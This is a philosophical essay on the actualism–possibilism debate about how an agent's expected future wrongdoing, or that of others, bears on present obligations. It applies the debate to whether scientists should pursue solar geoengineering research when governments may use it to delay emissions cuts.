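# Actualism and Possibilism When Others Are Expected to Act Wrongly: The Case of Solar Geoengineering Research

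## The Professor Procrastinate case and the question it raises for research

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in moral philosophy about how a person's later failings affect what she ought to do now. Actualists hold that whether she ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if she did it, including any wrong she would freely do later. Possibilists hold that she ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action she can carry out, whether or not she would do so. Philosophers have mostly debated this using cases in which one person makes both the earlier choice and the later one. Scientists and their funders face a similar problem when they decide whether to plan around the failures they expect from governments or around the best that governments could do. Solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting sunlight or letting more heat escape to cool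 the Earth, is a good case for studying this problem because defenders and critics of research on it both argue from predictions about how governments will behave.

### A review that would never arrive

The standard case is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, introduced it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in their 1986 defence of actualism. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen tell it roughly this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student wants the professor to review a paper before the student presents it as a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and ends up with a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review,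 the student gets no offer. Nothing prevents her from writing it, but if she agreed, she would keep putting it off and never do it.

Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0. The numbers are only an illustration, since Timmerman and Cohen simply rank the outcomes. As long as everyone knows what the professor would do, only the order of the numbers matters.

An actualist compares what would happen if the professor agreed with what would happen if she declined. Agreeing would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so she ought to decline. A possibilist starts from the best thing the professor can do from here on, which is to agree and then write the review, for a value of 10. She cannot do that without agreeing, so she ought to agree. The possibilist knows that she would not write the review, but holds that this would be a further wrong and does not excuse her from agreeing.

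In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker thinks that each side succeeds in reducing the other to absurdity, since possibilists would have the professor walk into a disaster she can foresee, while actualists would excuse her from a duty because she is going to neglect it.

### What the two sides are disagreeing about

The "ought" in both verdicts expresses a moral obligation, not a prediction of what the professor will do or advice about her own interests. Writers on the subject usually assume that a person is obliged to bring about the best outcome she can, mainly because this makes the cases easy to state. But as Timmerman and Cohen point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the puzzle arises for anyone who thinks that the good an act would do is at least one reason in its favour.

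Both sides also accept that there are facts about what a person would freely do in circumstances that may never come about. "If she agreed, she would not write the review" is a fact of this kind. It is compatible with her being able to write. The professor has a vice, in Baker's phrase, "not a compulsion", and if she sat down to the job she would finish it. People make such predictions about one another constantly without supposing that the other person has no choice. Baker knows that his wife will say no if he suggests going out to eat tonight, and he still believes her free to say yes. (Philosophers usually write as if these facts were definite, so that there is always something a person *would* do and not merely something she might do. The debate survives without that simplification, because a strong likelihood that the professor will let the student down raises much the same difficulty.)

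An actualist and a possibilist can agree about everything the professor is able to do and everything she would do. They disagree about whether "agree and then write" should count among the options against which to judge her present choice, given that she would not go through with it. Timmerman and Cohen give an everyday example in *Actualism and possibilism*. Brandi's friend Ellen has invited her to a local bar to hear Ellen play. Brandi could go and be supportive, which would be best. But Ellen is a mediocre musician, and if Brandi went, she would get irritated and be unkind, which would hurt Ellen more than if Brandi had stayed at home.

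Obligation can be objective or subjective, and the difference matters a good deal when the later act is a government's. Objective obligation depends on all the morally relevant facts, whether or not the agent knows them. Subjective obligation depends on what the agent believes, or on what her evidence supports. Suppose the professor has met every previous deadline and has no reason to suspect that she will miss this one, though she will. According to actualism, she objectively ought to decline, because agreeing would in fact produce a value of 0. But she has good reason to expect that agreeing would produce a value of 10, so she subjectively ought to agree. Baker avoids this conflict by assuming that the professor knows all the relevant facts and reasons well about them, which makes the two obligations coincide.

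No scientist is in that position with governments. She can have at most good evidence about how they will behave, so the obligation she can act on is the subjective one. The objective version is still useful because it separates the simpler question of what she ought to do if the gloomy prediction is true from the harder question of what she ought to do when it is only probable.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection and the fear of delay

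The most discussed form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Operators would release tiny reflective particles, or a gas such as sulphur dioxide that forms them, in the stratosphere, which starts about 8 kilometres up at high latitudes and 20 kilometres up in the tropics. The particles would scatter a little sunlight back into space. Volcanic eruptions are a partial precedent. Sulphur from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.3°C at the peak, according to the Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025). Interest has grown because present policies are projected to lead to a peak warming of roughly 3.1°C this century, far above the 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement. The method also looks cheap. In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, the philosopher Britta Clark cites estimates of 2 to 10 billion dollars a year,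 against trillions a year for replacing fossil fuels, though she warns that the geoengineering estimates leave out governance, monitoring and any compensation for countries that the cooling harms.

Scientists nonetheless agree that it cannot replace mitigation, the cutting of greenhouse gas emissions, because it masks warming without removing the cause. The particles last only a year or two in the stratosphere, whereas about a fifth of any carbon dioxide emitted is still in the air after a thousand years. Operators would have to keep injecting particles, perhaps for decades or centuries. If they stopped, the masked warming would return within a decade or two, too fast for many ecosystems to adapt, and the jump would be worse the more carbon dioxide had built up. Even while the injections continued, the oceans would keep acidifying, and rainfall in some regions might shift for the worse. The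 Royal Society concludes that the technique would at best supplement further emissions cuts.

The moral hazard objection is that research on solar geoengineering will lead governments to cut emissions less than they should, because they will not treat geoengineering as a supplement to those cuts. The term comes from insurance, where people who feel protected from a loss may take less care to avoid it. Some politicians' remarks already support this worry. Clark quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, praising geoengineering for its promise of dealing with global warming "for just a few billion dollars a year."

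The prediction is reasonable but not established. *Mitigation Displacement*, a 2024 SRM360 review by Pete Irvine, Tyler Felgenhauer and Mark Turner, reports that members of the public who learn about solar geoengineering do not, on average, become less willing to support emissions cuts, and in some studies they become more willing. In an experiment that compared three descriptions of the technology, support for cuts fell only among people who had read that it was a "great solution" and that little more would be necessary. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but the objection is about governments, and surveys of individuals provide very little evidence of how governments, companies or lobbies would respond. Irvine and his colleagues think it likely that some interest groups will promote the technology as an alternative to rapid cuts.

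It is also somewhat unclear what would count as the bad outcome. Almost everyone who writes about solar geoengineering says that it must not delay emissions cuts. Yet in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (2025), Clark points out that in standard economic models of climate policy, the best response to the technology becoming available is to cut emissions more slowly, because it reduces the climate risk that is weighed against the cost of cutting quickly. Someone who trusts those models may think a slower pace is right, while someone else may see any departure from the pace that would have been right without the technology as exactly the failure to fear. The moral hazard objection assumes that the delay would be wrong, and the argument about research can proceed on that assumption without first settling what the right pace is.

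People who share the prediction draw different lessons from it. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that reliance on technologies like solar geoengineering tends to weaken mitigation, and that governments should avoid solar geoengineering or, at worst, rely on it as little as possible. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* starts from a similar prediction but defends research. It argues that the technology will crowd out some emissions cuts and that vested interests will certainly exploit it, but that neither is a reason to give up studying it. More data on what governments would do will not by itself resolve this disagreement, because part of it concerns what a researcher ought to do once she predicts wrongdoing.

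### The same numbers for a research programme

Suppose that a group of scientists must decide whether to carry out a research programme on stratospheric aerosol injection. The programme is large enough to make deployment possible within a reasonable time, which is how Clark understands "research" in this debate. Whether to deploy the technology is a separate decision, which the world has not made, as Kushnir noted in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026). If the scientists go ahead and governments use the results alongside emissions cuts, the outcome is worth 10. If they do no research, it is worth 6, because governments cut emissions too slowly and nobody has a way to reduce the heat in the meantime. If they go ahead and governments use the research as an excuse to delay cuts, it is worth 0. Suppose also that governments could use the research well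 but would in fact use it as an excuse.

| Value | The professor | The research programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | She agrees and writes the review | Scientists do the research, and governments use it alongside emissions cuts |
| 6 | She declines | Scientists do no research |
| 0 | She agrees and does not write it | Scientists do the research, and governments use it as an excuse to delay cuts |

Two of these suppositions are open to dispute. The first is that governments would misuse the research. If they would use it well, going ahead would lead to 10, and actualists and possibilists would both favor it. The second is that misused research is worse than no research. Clark describes the real choice as one between insufficient emissions cuts and even more delay with a possible way to relieve some of the harm that delay does, and she doesn't say which is worse. A defender of research might well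 think the second option is better and value misused research at, say, 7 instead of 0. Both views would then favor research even if governments would misuse it. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 describe the case in which the two views disagree, because research could lead to the best outcome but would actually lead to the worst.

The professor who agrees to the review is also the one who fails to write it, whereas the scientists who do the research are not the ones who put off the emissions cuts. The verdicts on the professor therefore may not carry over directly to the scientists. If they did, the actualist would tell the scientists to leave the research alone, since 6 is better than 0, and the possibilist would tell them to go ahead, since the research is part of the course that leads to 10.

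This raises a problem for the possibilist's reasoning. The possibilist says the professor ought to agree because she can both agree and write the review on her own. A scientist has no comparable power over a parliament or a ministry. She can do the research as well as anyone could and still get 0, because others must take the step that turns 0 into 10. It also affects the usual objection to actualism, which is that the professor treats her own will as a fixed fact when she pleads that she would never have written the review. Baker calls it inauthentic to regard one's own dispositions in the way one regards another person's. A scientist who takes the conduct of governments as given does not make that mistake, because she is considering what other people will do.

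The argument for planning around the worst is less secure than it may look. Governments are as free to do the right thing as the professor is, and scientists have some influence over what governments do. Together, scientists and governments could reach 10 just as surely as the professor could by herself. Whether a researcher should protect the 6 or work towards the 10 depends on how much it matters that the later act is someone else's.

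## Actualism and possibilism about a person's own later acts

How much it matters that governments, not scientists, would do the later wrong depends on why a person's own later wrongs affect her duties. Scientists can face that question even when no government is involved. Suppose a research group could run a programme on stratospheric aerosol injection and publish the discouraging results as fully as the encouraging ones. But if it ran the programme, it would in fact leave the discouraging results unpublished, and the world would end up with a more favourable view of the technology than if nobody had studied it. The group is in Professor Procrastinate's position, and actualists and possibilists will disagree about whether it ought to begin. Their disagreement grew out of a puzzle in the logic of obligation that explains much about how each side came to define its view.

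### The puzzle about utilitarianism

In *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), Hector-Neri Castañeda argued from two assumptions that utilitarianism contradicts itself. The first, the conjunction principle, is that if a person ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B. With O standing for "ought", this is O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B). The principle seems almost trivially true, since someone who ought to feed the cat and lock the door surely ought to lock the door. The second assumption, which Castañeda took every utilitarian to share, is that a person ought to do something if and only if doing it would produce a greater balance of good over bad than anything else she could do instead.

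Timmerman and Cohen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate the supposed contradiction with a case from Fred Westphal. On a warm morning, the best thing a teacher can do is open the window for air and shut the door to keep out noise. He ought to do both, so by the conjunction principle he ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. Castañeda reasoned that each act must then do more good than any alternative, so each must do more good than the other.

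Lars Bergström answered this well by counting two acts as alternatives only if a person cannot do both. The teacher's acts with the window and the door are therefore not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Westphal instead proposed assigning each act a time, so that its alternatives are only the other acts the person could do at that time. They also held that an act is permissible when it belongs to the best set of acts open to the person, which makes them the earliest possibilists, though they did not use the word.

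In 1972 Harold Zellner showed that giving times to acts does not remove the contradiction between the conjunction principle and the utilitarian principle. Cohen and Timmerman illustrate his point in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. It would be best for Bill to agree to teach Ted's class next week and then teach it. It would be second best to suggest George, an inferior instructor, and worst to agree and not turn up, which is what Bill would do if he agreed. Agreeing and teaching is the best thing Bill can do, so by the conjunction principle he ought to agree. But because he wouldn't turn up, agreeing is not the best thing he can do at that moment, so by the utilitarian principle it is false that he ought to agree. This time the contradiction comes from what Bill would freely do. Zellner concluded that the utilitarian principle is false.

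### What a person could do and what she would do

Four years later, Holly Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently built theories around cases like Bill's. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Goldman (1976) took her motto from a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell*, who recommends "the lower act which one can manage and sustain" over the higher act one would bungle. She asks when a person ought *now* to do something *later*, and both modern definitions have this form.

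According to possibilism, a person ought at a time t to do an act at a time t′ if and only if she can do it at t′ and it belongs to the best course of action open to her from t′ to the last moment at which she can act. According to actualism in its simplest form, a person ought at t to do an act at t′ if and only if she can do it at t′ and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else at t′. Suppose she is deciding whether to teach a summer course that will help students only if she teaches it well. According to possibilism she should ask whether she could teach it well, whereas according to actualism she should ask whether she would in fact teach it well.

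Both definitions contain the word "can", and Goldman's paper has an account of it that possibilists still use. A person can now do something later if there is a series of acts leading up to it such that she can do the first of them now, would be able to do the second once she had done the first, and so on to the end. Goldman, at her desk, could buy a Coke in five minutes' time, because she could get up, would then be able to walk to the machine, and would then be able to put in a quarter. Whether she would choose to take each step does not come into it. By this test the professor can write the review. (Goldman came to think the test too generous, and securitists, who count as options only what a person can now make sure of, agree with her.)

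Goldman at first found possibilism attractive because it never produces conflicting instructions and it explains why people often have a duty to do things that are valuable only as preparation. She rejected it because of cases in which the preparation would be wasted. Suppose she is choosing a birthday present for her sister, who would enjoy a record more than a book. If she bought the record, she would grow so fond of it that she would keep it and, with no money left, send nothing. If she bought the book, she would send it. It seemed obvious to her that she ought to buy the book.

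Goldman supported this judgement with comparisons, two of which have had lasting influence. The first is with other people. A teacher who knows that students would read confidential papers does not leave them lying around her office, and nobody thinks she should act as if the students were going to behave well. Goldman saw no reason for the teacher to treat her own weaknesses differently. The teacher may decide today not to read a file tomorrow and then change her mind, so to that extent she has no more direct control over her own future conduct than over anyone else's. Goldman took it as common ground that we plan around other people's failings and argued for extending the practice to our own. If her starting point is sound, scientists who plan around governments' failings are following a practice that needs no defence.

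Her other comparison is with prudence. Someone who knows that she will sometimes not bother with a diaphragm may sensibly choose the Pill, even if her doctor thinks the diaphragm medically preferable. Christopher Woodard later made the same point with a man who is afraid of flying. It would be best for him to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if he bought the ticket he would not board, and this seems relevant to whether he should buy it. Woodard argued that if prudence takes account of such facts, it would be odd for morality to ignore them. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, agrees that morality and prudence should be treated alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that the man ought to buy the ticket and board, because boarding is under his control. This is consistent, but it means the man should buy a ticket he will not use, and I doubt many travellers would find that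 persuasive.

### How simple actualism produces duties that conflict

Goldman immediately found a flaw in the simple definition of actualism. The professor's case illustrates it, using values of 10 if she agrees and writes, 6 if she declines, and 0 if she agrees and does not write.

1. If the professor agreed, she would not write, and the outcome would be worth 0. If she declined, it would be worth 6. So she ought to decline.
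2. Agreeing and then writing is also something she can do. If she did it, the outcome would be worth 10, which is more than any other course would produce. So she ought to agree and write.
3. She cannot decline and also agree and write. So she has two duties that she cannot fulfil together.
4. By the conjunction principle, if she ought to agree and write, she ought to agree.
5. But agreeing would lead to 0 and declining to 6. So it is false that she ought to agree.

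Two duties that nobody could fulfil together are already a problem for actualism, and adding the conjunction principle produces a contradiction. The contradiction arises because an actualist takes into account the prediction that the professor won't write when evaluating "agree", but not when evaluating "agree and write", since the second option already supposes that she writes.

Goldman's example shows that the trouble can also arise between single acts. Jones can go to the office or stay at home. At the office she could attend a faculty meeting, where her vote would pass a language requirement that the college ought to have, or she could talk to a student. At home she could do research for her lectures or wash the laundry. Voting for the requirement would be best. But nobody has told Jones that it is on the agenda, so if she went to the office she would talk to the student instead, wrongly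 conclude that he was faking his psychological problems, and discourage him from getting help he badly needs. Attending the meeting would still turn out better than talking to the student, her alternative at the office, and doing research would turn out better than washing the laundry, her alternative at home. So simple actualism implies that Jones ought to be at the meeting and also ought to be at home doing research at the same hour.

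Goldman fixes this by taking the choices in order. Jones first compares only the acts she can do immediately, judging each by what would follow it. Staying at home would lead to a morning's work on her lectures and going to the office would lead to the student's breakdown, so she ought to stay at home. She then compares only the acts open to her after staying at home, and finds research better than laundry. Next she compares what she could do after the research, and so on. She never considers the meeting, because she could reach it only through an act she ought not to do. Sobel reached a similar result by ranking only whole lives that some single act, available now, would secure.

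This means that the professor ought to decline. She has no duty to agree and write, because agreeing already fails the test. The repair removes the conflict, but it also removes any duty to give the student the review. Goldman concedes in a footnote that her principles could still clash with the conjunction principle if every act consists of shorter acts. She thinks the conjunction principle deserves extreme scepticism anyway, but she prefers to avoid the clash by limiting the size of the acts to which her own principles apply.

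### Jackson and Pargetter's answer

Jackson and Pargetter (1986) kept both the professor's duties and gave up the conjunction principle. They agree with Goldman that an option's value depends on what would in fact happen if the agent took it. But they hold that what a person ought to do is always relative to a set of options. If the options are agreeing and declining, the professor ought to decline. If the options are the longer courses of action open to her, she ought to agree and write. These answer different questions, and Jackson and Pargetter think conflicting answers are a problem only when they come from the same set of options.

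An obvious worry is that the professor must now do wrong whatever she does. Their reply, which the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes at length, is that she can avoid wrongdoing by agreeing and then writing, as possibilists recommend. She has a duty to decline only because she would fail to write if she agreed. If she did agree and write, that would not have been true of her, so she would have had no duty to decline and would have done everything she ought.

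The post accepts the reply when there is a definite fact about what she would do, but argues that it fails when there is only a high probability. If the professor was overwhelmingly likely to let the student down, that remains true even if she ends up writing the review. The reason for declining therefore still holds, and she will have violated a duty by agreeing. The post's solution is to deny that she has a duty to agree and write. It holds that she ought to decline, and that agreeing and then writing the review would be good but not required. *Probabilism* starts from a related doubt, that the future may be open and contain no settled facts about what people would freely do. It offers a third position meant to respect the intuitions on both sides.

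Making "ought" relative to a set of options also produces some strange instructions. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and that if he did not gamble he would kill. If the options are gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble. Ralph Wedgwood and others find this unacceptable, because he could go to work instead. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he ought to go to work when the options are all three. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), another post on the same blog, the remaining dispute is about words. Everyone agrees that gambling is better than killing and that going to work is better than both, and the only question is which of these comparisons is relevant to the English sentence "Ought I to gamble?"

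That may be right about the gambler, but giving up the conjunction principle creates a problem that is harder to dismiss as verbal. The professor now has to accept that she ought to agree and write the review, and that it is false that she ought to agree, even though she can't write it without agreeing. If the point of asking what she ought to do is to decide what to do, then "I ought to agree and write the review, but I ought not to agree" doesn't help her. Jackson and Pargetter can tell her which answer belongs to which set of options, but she still has to decide which set to use when she replies to the student.

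### Whether possibilism requires disasters

Possibilism avoids these logical problems. The professor ought to agree and write, so she ought to agree, and she has no conflicting duty. The usual objection is that if she agreed, as possibilists think she ought, she would bring about the worst of the three outcomes. Objectors hold that nobody has a duty to do what would bring about the worst outcome when something much better is easily available.

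One might dismiss this when only a job offer is at stake, but Cohen and Timmerman give a case in which people would die. Alice's former partner has invited her to his wedding. It would be best if she went and stayed sober. But whatever she resolves beforehand, if she went she would get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians. She can stay sober, in the sense that nothing would prevent her from refusing the drinks. So possibilists must say that she ought to accept the invitation, and they would have to say so even if she would kill thirty pedestrians.

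Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman reply that the objection confuses an unconditional obligation, which concerns the best that a person can do, with a conditional one, which concerns what she ought to do given that some better thing will not be done. The professor's best option is to agree and write, which is worth 10, so she ought unconditionally to do that. If she does not write, declining is worth 6 and agreeing is worth 0, so *given that she will not write*, she ought to decline. Possibilists can accept both statements. They deny that one can add the premise "she will not write" and conclude that she ought unconditionally to decline, because although the premise is true, she could make it false. If an illness were going to prevent her from writing, she could no longer agree and write, and possibilists would say that she ought unconditionally to decline.

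This reply also lets possibilists explain why actualism seems right in these cases without accepting it. When a colleague says, "You should turn this down, because you'll never get round to it," the advice is conditional on the professor's not writing it. She cannot take it as releasing her from her duty, and the colleague could add, "Unless you're actually going to write it this time, which is what you ought to do." That addition would make little sense if her duty to decline were unconditional. Similarly, in Goldman's birthday present case, the giver ought to buy the book given that she would keep the record, but her sister would still have a fair complaint if she learned why she had not received the record. On this account, people drawn to actualism are right about what the professor should do if she is going to fail, but they mistake this conditional claim for an unconditional one.

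As an account of what we say about the professor, this seems to me better than the actualist's.

The distinction between conditional and unconditional duties helps less in Alice's case. She knows that she would drive home drunk, and she needs to answer the invitation today. Three people die if she acts on her unconditional duty to accept, whereas nobody dies if she acts on her conditional duty to decline, which is what actualists say she should do anyway. Cohen and Timmerman think that the distinction makes possibilism easier to accept but leaves it in tension with the idea that people ought to do what would turn out best. A possibilist can answer that Alice has an even better way to save the pedestrians, which is to go and not drink. That is true, but she would drink if she went, and the pedestrians would still die.

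### Whether bad character cancels duties

The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own vices. A conscientious colleague in the professor's place would write the review if she agreed to, so according to actualism she ought to agree. The professor is just as able to write it, but actualism relieves her of the duty to agree simply because she wouldn't. In some versions of the case, the professor would fail to write the review only because she already intends not to, so it seems that a person can escape a duty by planning to neglect it.

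Goldman and Sobel can only accept this and insist that ignoring the professor's failings would harm the student more. Jackson and Pargetter can add that the professor still has a duty to agree and write, which she violates when she declines. Possibilists find this half-hearted, because on Jackson and Pargetter's view it is still false that she ought to agree.

Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, extend the complaint to blame. Gabi has 500 dollars and wants a new tablet. If she still has the money tomorrow, she will be able to use it to save three lives, but she would buy the tablet instead. She knows this, so she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. By actualist standards she acts permissibly, since keeping the money would save nobody. Most people also accept that someone is not to blame for doing what she believes is permissible, if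 she does it for the right reasons and no bad ones. It follows that Gabi is not to blame for buying the tablet today, although she would have been to blame if she had waited and bought it tomorrow.

Timmerman and Swenson think an actualist can resist the last step. He can adopt a view like Jackson and Pargetter's, on which Gabi does violate a duty, or he can trace her blame to her earlier choices. If Gabi made herself into someone who would let three people die for a tablet, she may be to blame for a purchase that is permissible in itself. But tracing works only if she is responsible for her character, and Timmerman and Swenson admit that an actualist who relies on it must accept some uncomfortable verdicts about people who are not responsible for theirs.

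Timmerman and Swenson offer another pair of cases that bears on how a person should regard her own future choices. John sees a child drowning and believes he could easily save her, but is too lazy to try. In one version, unknown to him, there are sharks in the water that would have killed him before he reached her. In the other there are no sharks, but if he had started swimming he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. Either way, the child would have died even if he had jumped in. John is to blame for not trying in both versions, but he seems to be to blame for her death only in the version without sharks. Possibilists can explain this easily, because only in that version could he have saved her. Timmerman and Swenson offer actualists a principle that gives the same result. Roughly, a person can be to blame for a bad outcome if some series of acts would have prevented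 it and he would have had a duty, given his beliefs, to take each step once he had taken the ones before. They recognise that this is close to possibilism about blame. It suggests that even actualists have reason to treat a person's own future choices differently from external obstacles.

The complaint is more serious when the act is killing. Suppose that if a murderer killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow, but if he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow. Actualists judge today's act by what would follow it, and one death is better than ten, so it seems that he ought to kill someone today. But he could refrain on both days, and no one is forcing him to kill. The possibilist says that an acceptable moral theory cannot require a man to commit a murder when the only worse alternative is more murders of his own.

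Rejecting utilitarianism does little to avoid this verdict. Goldman designed her principles to fit moral theories of every kind, including those that count killing as wrong in itself and not just for its effects. But the principles still require adding up the moral value of the acts that would follow, and ten wrongful killings will normally weigh more than one. To escape the verdict, an actualist would need a prohibition on killing that holds however many killings the agent would otherwise commit later, and this would limit how much the prediction can affect what the agent ought to do.

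Jackson and Pargetter can say that the murderer who kills one person today violates his duty to kill no one over the two days, but Goldman and Sobel cannot say even that. Actualists still have a reason for their verdict, since nine people who would otherwise die are alive at the end of the second day. Possibilists can say that the murderer ought to kill nobody and that, given that he will otherwise kill ten, he ought to kill only one. This use of conditional obligation suits the murderer better than it suited Alice, because few people want to tell him that he has done his duty, whereas many would want to tell Alice that she did hers by staying at home.

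### Apathetic Andy and precautions against oneself

Possibilism can excuse people too easily, even though possibilists present it as the more demanding view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timmerman and Cohen describe Apathetic Andy, a character based on an argument by Timmerman and Swenson. Tomorrow Andy can give his spare income to charity. Tonight he can play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer, who has written on the duty to help people in need. Andy would donate the money if he read Singer, but would spend it on more games if he played tonight. He finds philosophy tedious. Playing and then donating would be as good as reading and then donating, and no other course of action would be better.

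Possibilism implies that Andy may play games tonight, since playing is part of one of the best courses open to him. If he plays, he will keep the money tomorrow, but a possibilist counts that as a separate wrong. Actualism implies that he ought to read instead. So in this case, only actualism implies that Andy has a duty to do something about his bad character.

In Timmerman and Swenson's version, the man is Lazy Larry and the gift is 500 dollars, which would save three lives. There is no tie, because his playing would give his opponents a tiny bit more pleasure, so the best course is to play and then donate. Possibilism therefore implies that he ought not to read Singer, although he believes he will save the three people only if he reads it.

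A possibilist might be satisfied that Larry will be to blame tomorrow, when he keeps the money. But suppose Larry is wrong about himself and finds the willpower to donate tomorrow. He will then have done nothing blameworthy tomorrow, but he still spent tonight on games while believing that three people would die as a result. Timmerman and Swenson see three possible responses. The possibilist can deny that Larry is to blame. She can say that he would have been to blame whether he played or read, even if nothing he did earlier put him in that position. Or she can say that he is to blame for playing, which was right, but would not have been to blame for reading, which would have been wrong. They think the second response is the least bad, but still a real problem for possibilists, comparable to the one that Gabi's case raises for actualists.

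The difficulty extends to any precaution a person takes against her own failings. The research group that would leave discouraging results unpublished might prevent this by publicly registering its plans before it starts and committing to publish everything. Suppose that registration would take a few weeks and that, once registered, the group would keep its word. An actualist will say that the group ought to register. A possibilist will say that registering wastes those weeks, because the best course is to publish everything without registering, and the group can do that. She can also say that the group ought to register given that it would otherwise suppress results, but the useful instruction is then again the conditional one.

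Timmerman and Swenson cite a similar point from Holly Smith (formerly Goldman), who remarked in 2014 that possibilism seems to have trouble explaining why anyone ought to gather evidence before acting. A person who does not investigate can often still do the right thing later, if only by a lucky guess, so her best course of action may not include investigating. This difficulty concerns objective obligation, and a possibilist can try to answer it by ranking courses of action by their expected value, as Zimmerman does. The value of an investigation would then depend on how likely a person is to choose well without it.

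## Control, and why other people's acts count differently

By registering its plans in advance, a research group can ensure now that it will later do something it would otherwise fail to do. Simple actualism and possibilism both leave out the question of how much of its later conduct the group can settle now. From 1978 onwards, philosophers who wanted to repair the two views made that question central. It also bears on why a scientist should reason differently about a government's failures than about her own.

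### Two senses of "can"

Under Goldman's 1976 test of ability, the professor can agree to write the review and then write it, because each step is open to her when its time comes. Goldman abandoned this test in 1978. Suppose the professor would put the review off after agreeing to it, whatever she resolved today. Then no decision she can make today, when she has to answer the student, would get the review written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldman came to think people "could not make practical use of" an instruction like the one to agree and write the review. On her new account, a person can now do something later if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to.

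Two people who both pass the old test can differ on the new one. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore describes Professor Malice, whom a journal has invited to review a book by someone he dislikes. If Malice accepted intending to write a fair review, he would write one, but he is going to intend an unfair one. Portmore gives accepting and writing fairly a value of 100, declining 75, and accepting and writing unfairly −100. According to simple actualism, Malice ought to decline, because accepting would lead to −100. On Goldman's new account, he ought to accept and write the fair review, because he can do so just by wanting to, whereas a procrastinator whose resolutions never last does not have that option.

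The new account makes ability depend on what would happen if a person wanted something, but people do not directly control what they want. Later writers therefore mostly speak of intentions instead, and add that the person must be able to form the relevant intention.

Possibilists still use the 1976 sense of "can", whereas securitists and most actualists use the 1978 sense or something close to it. Everyone can agree that the procrastinating professor is able to write the review in the 1976 sense but not in the 1978 sense. They disagree about which sense determines her options.

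### The driver in the tunnel

Goldman's reason for changing her view came partly from a case in which everything happens at once. A driver is in a tunnel behind a slow lorry. Changing lanes is illegal there and would disrupt the traffic, though less if she accelerated as she did it. Her options, from best to worst, are:

1. stay in lane and keep her speed;
2. change lanes and accelerate;
3. change lanes without accelerating;
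4. stay in lane and accelerate, which would send her into the back of the lorry.

The driver is going to change lanes without accelerating. Someone who takes the lane change as given will say that she ought to accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Suppose she would not accelerate if she stayed in lane either. Someone who takes her speed as given will then say that she ought to stay in lane. Each piece of advice sounds right, but if she followed both she would hit the lorry.

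Both advisers treat as settled something that is up to the driver at that moment. She could stay in her lane and keep her speed, which would make it false that she is changing lanes. Goldman concluded that we should compare complete combinations of what a person can do at a given moment, rather than judge one part of her conduct by predicting another. Under Goldman's revised principle, a person ought to carry out the best complete combination that she can, in the 1978 sense of "can".

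Portmore makes the same point with a criminal named Katia, who is going to kill a police officer for his gun. The officer's brother will then come after her, and she will need the gun to defend herself. Nobody would conclude that she ought to kill the officer because she will need his gun, since the brother will come after her only because she kills him. Portmore's general principle is that when we work out whether a person ought to do one thing, we should not hold fixed whether she will do another thing over which she now has the same control.

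Cohen and Timmerman argue in *Actualism Has Control Issues* (2016) that simple actualists break this principle. In their example, a sadistic doctor, Suzy, can cure a patient completely with two injections of one drug. Two injections of another drug would cure him partially and give him half as many years, and anything else would kill him. She is going to give him nothing. If she began the complete cure, she would withhold the second injection, but if she began the partial cure, she would finish it. Actualists say that she ought to begin the partial cure, even though she is not going to. Yet they excuse her from beginning the complete cure because she would not give the second injection. If she has the same control over the first injection as over the second, it is hard to see why her unwillingness to give the second should excuse her when her unwillingness to give the first does not. Cohen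 and Timmerman propose holding fixed only those later acts that she cannot settle now by forming the right intentions.

The principle rules out some arguments that scientists might use. Suppose a group planning a study of stratospheric aerosol injection is going to announce it with a boastful press release. The group cannot argue that it ought to drop the study because the press release would mislead people, if it could just as easily decide now to write a sober one. But the principle allows precautions. Portmore accepts that a man who will freely drink too much tonight, whatever he now intends, ought to arrange a lift home, because he cannot now prevent the drinking.

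### Three positions between actualism and possibilism

Securitists base their view on this kind of present control. In Portmore's 2011 version, a course of action is an option for someone only if she would carry it out given intentions and attitudes that she is able to have now and that it would be reasonable for her to have. Suppose that at two o'clock, only the irrational belief that his life depends on a healthy meal would stop a man from eating pizza at six. He ought not to have that belief, so the healthy meal is not one of his options at two o'clock. But a person need not be able to intend every detail of a course of action for it to be an option. A student can make sure she finishes a doctorate without yet being able to intend to write about ideas she has not encountered.

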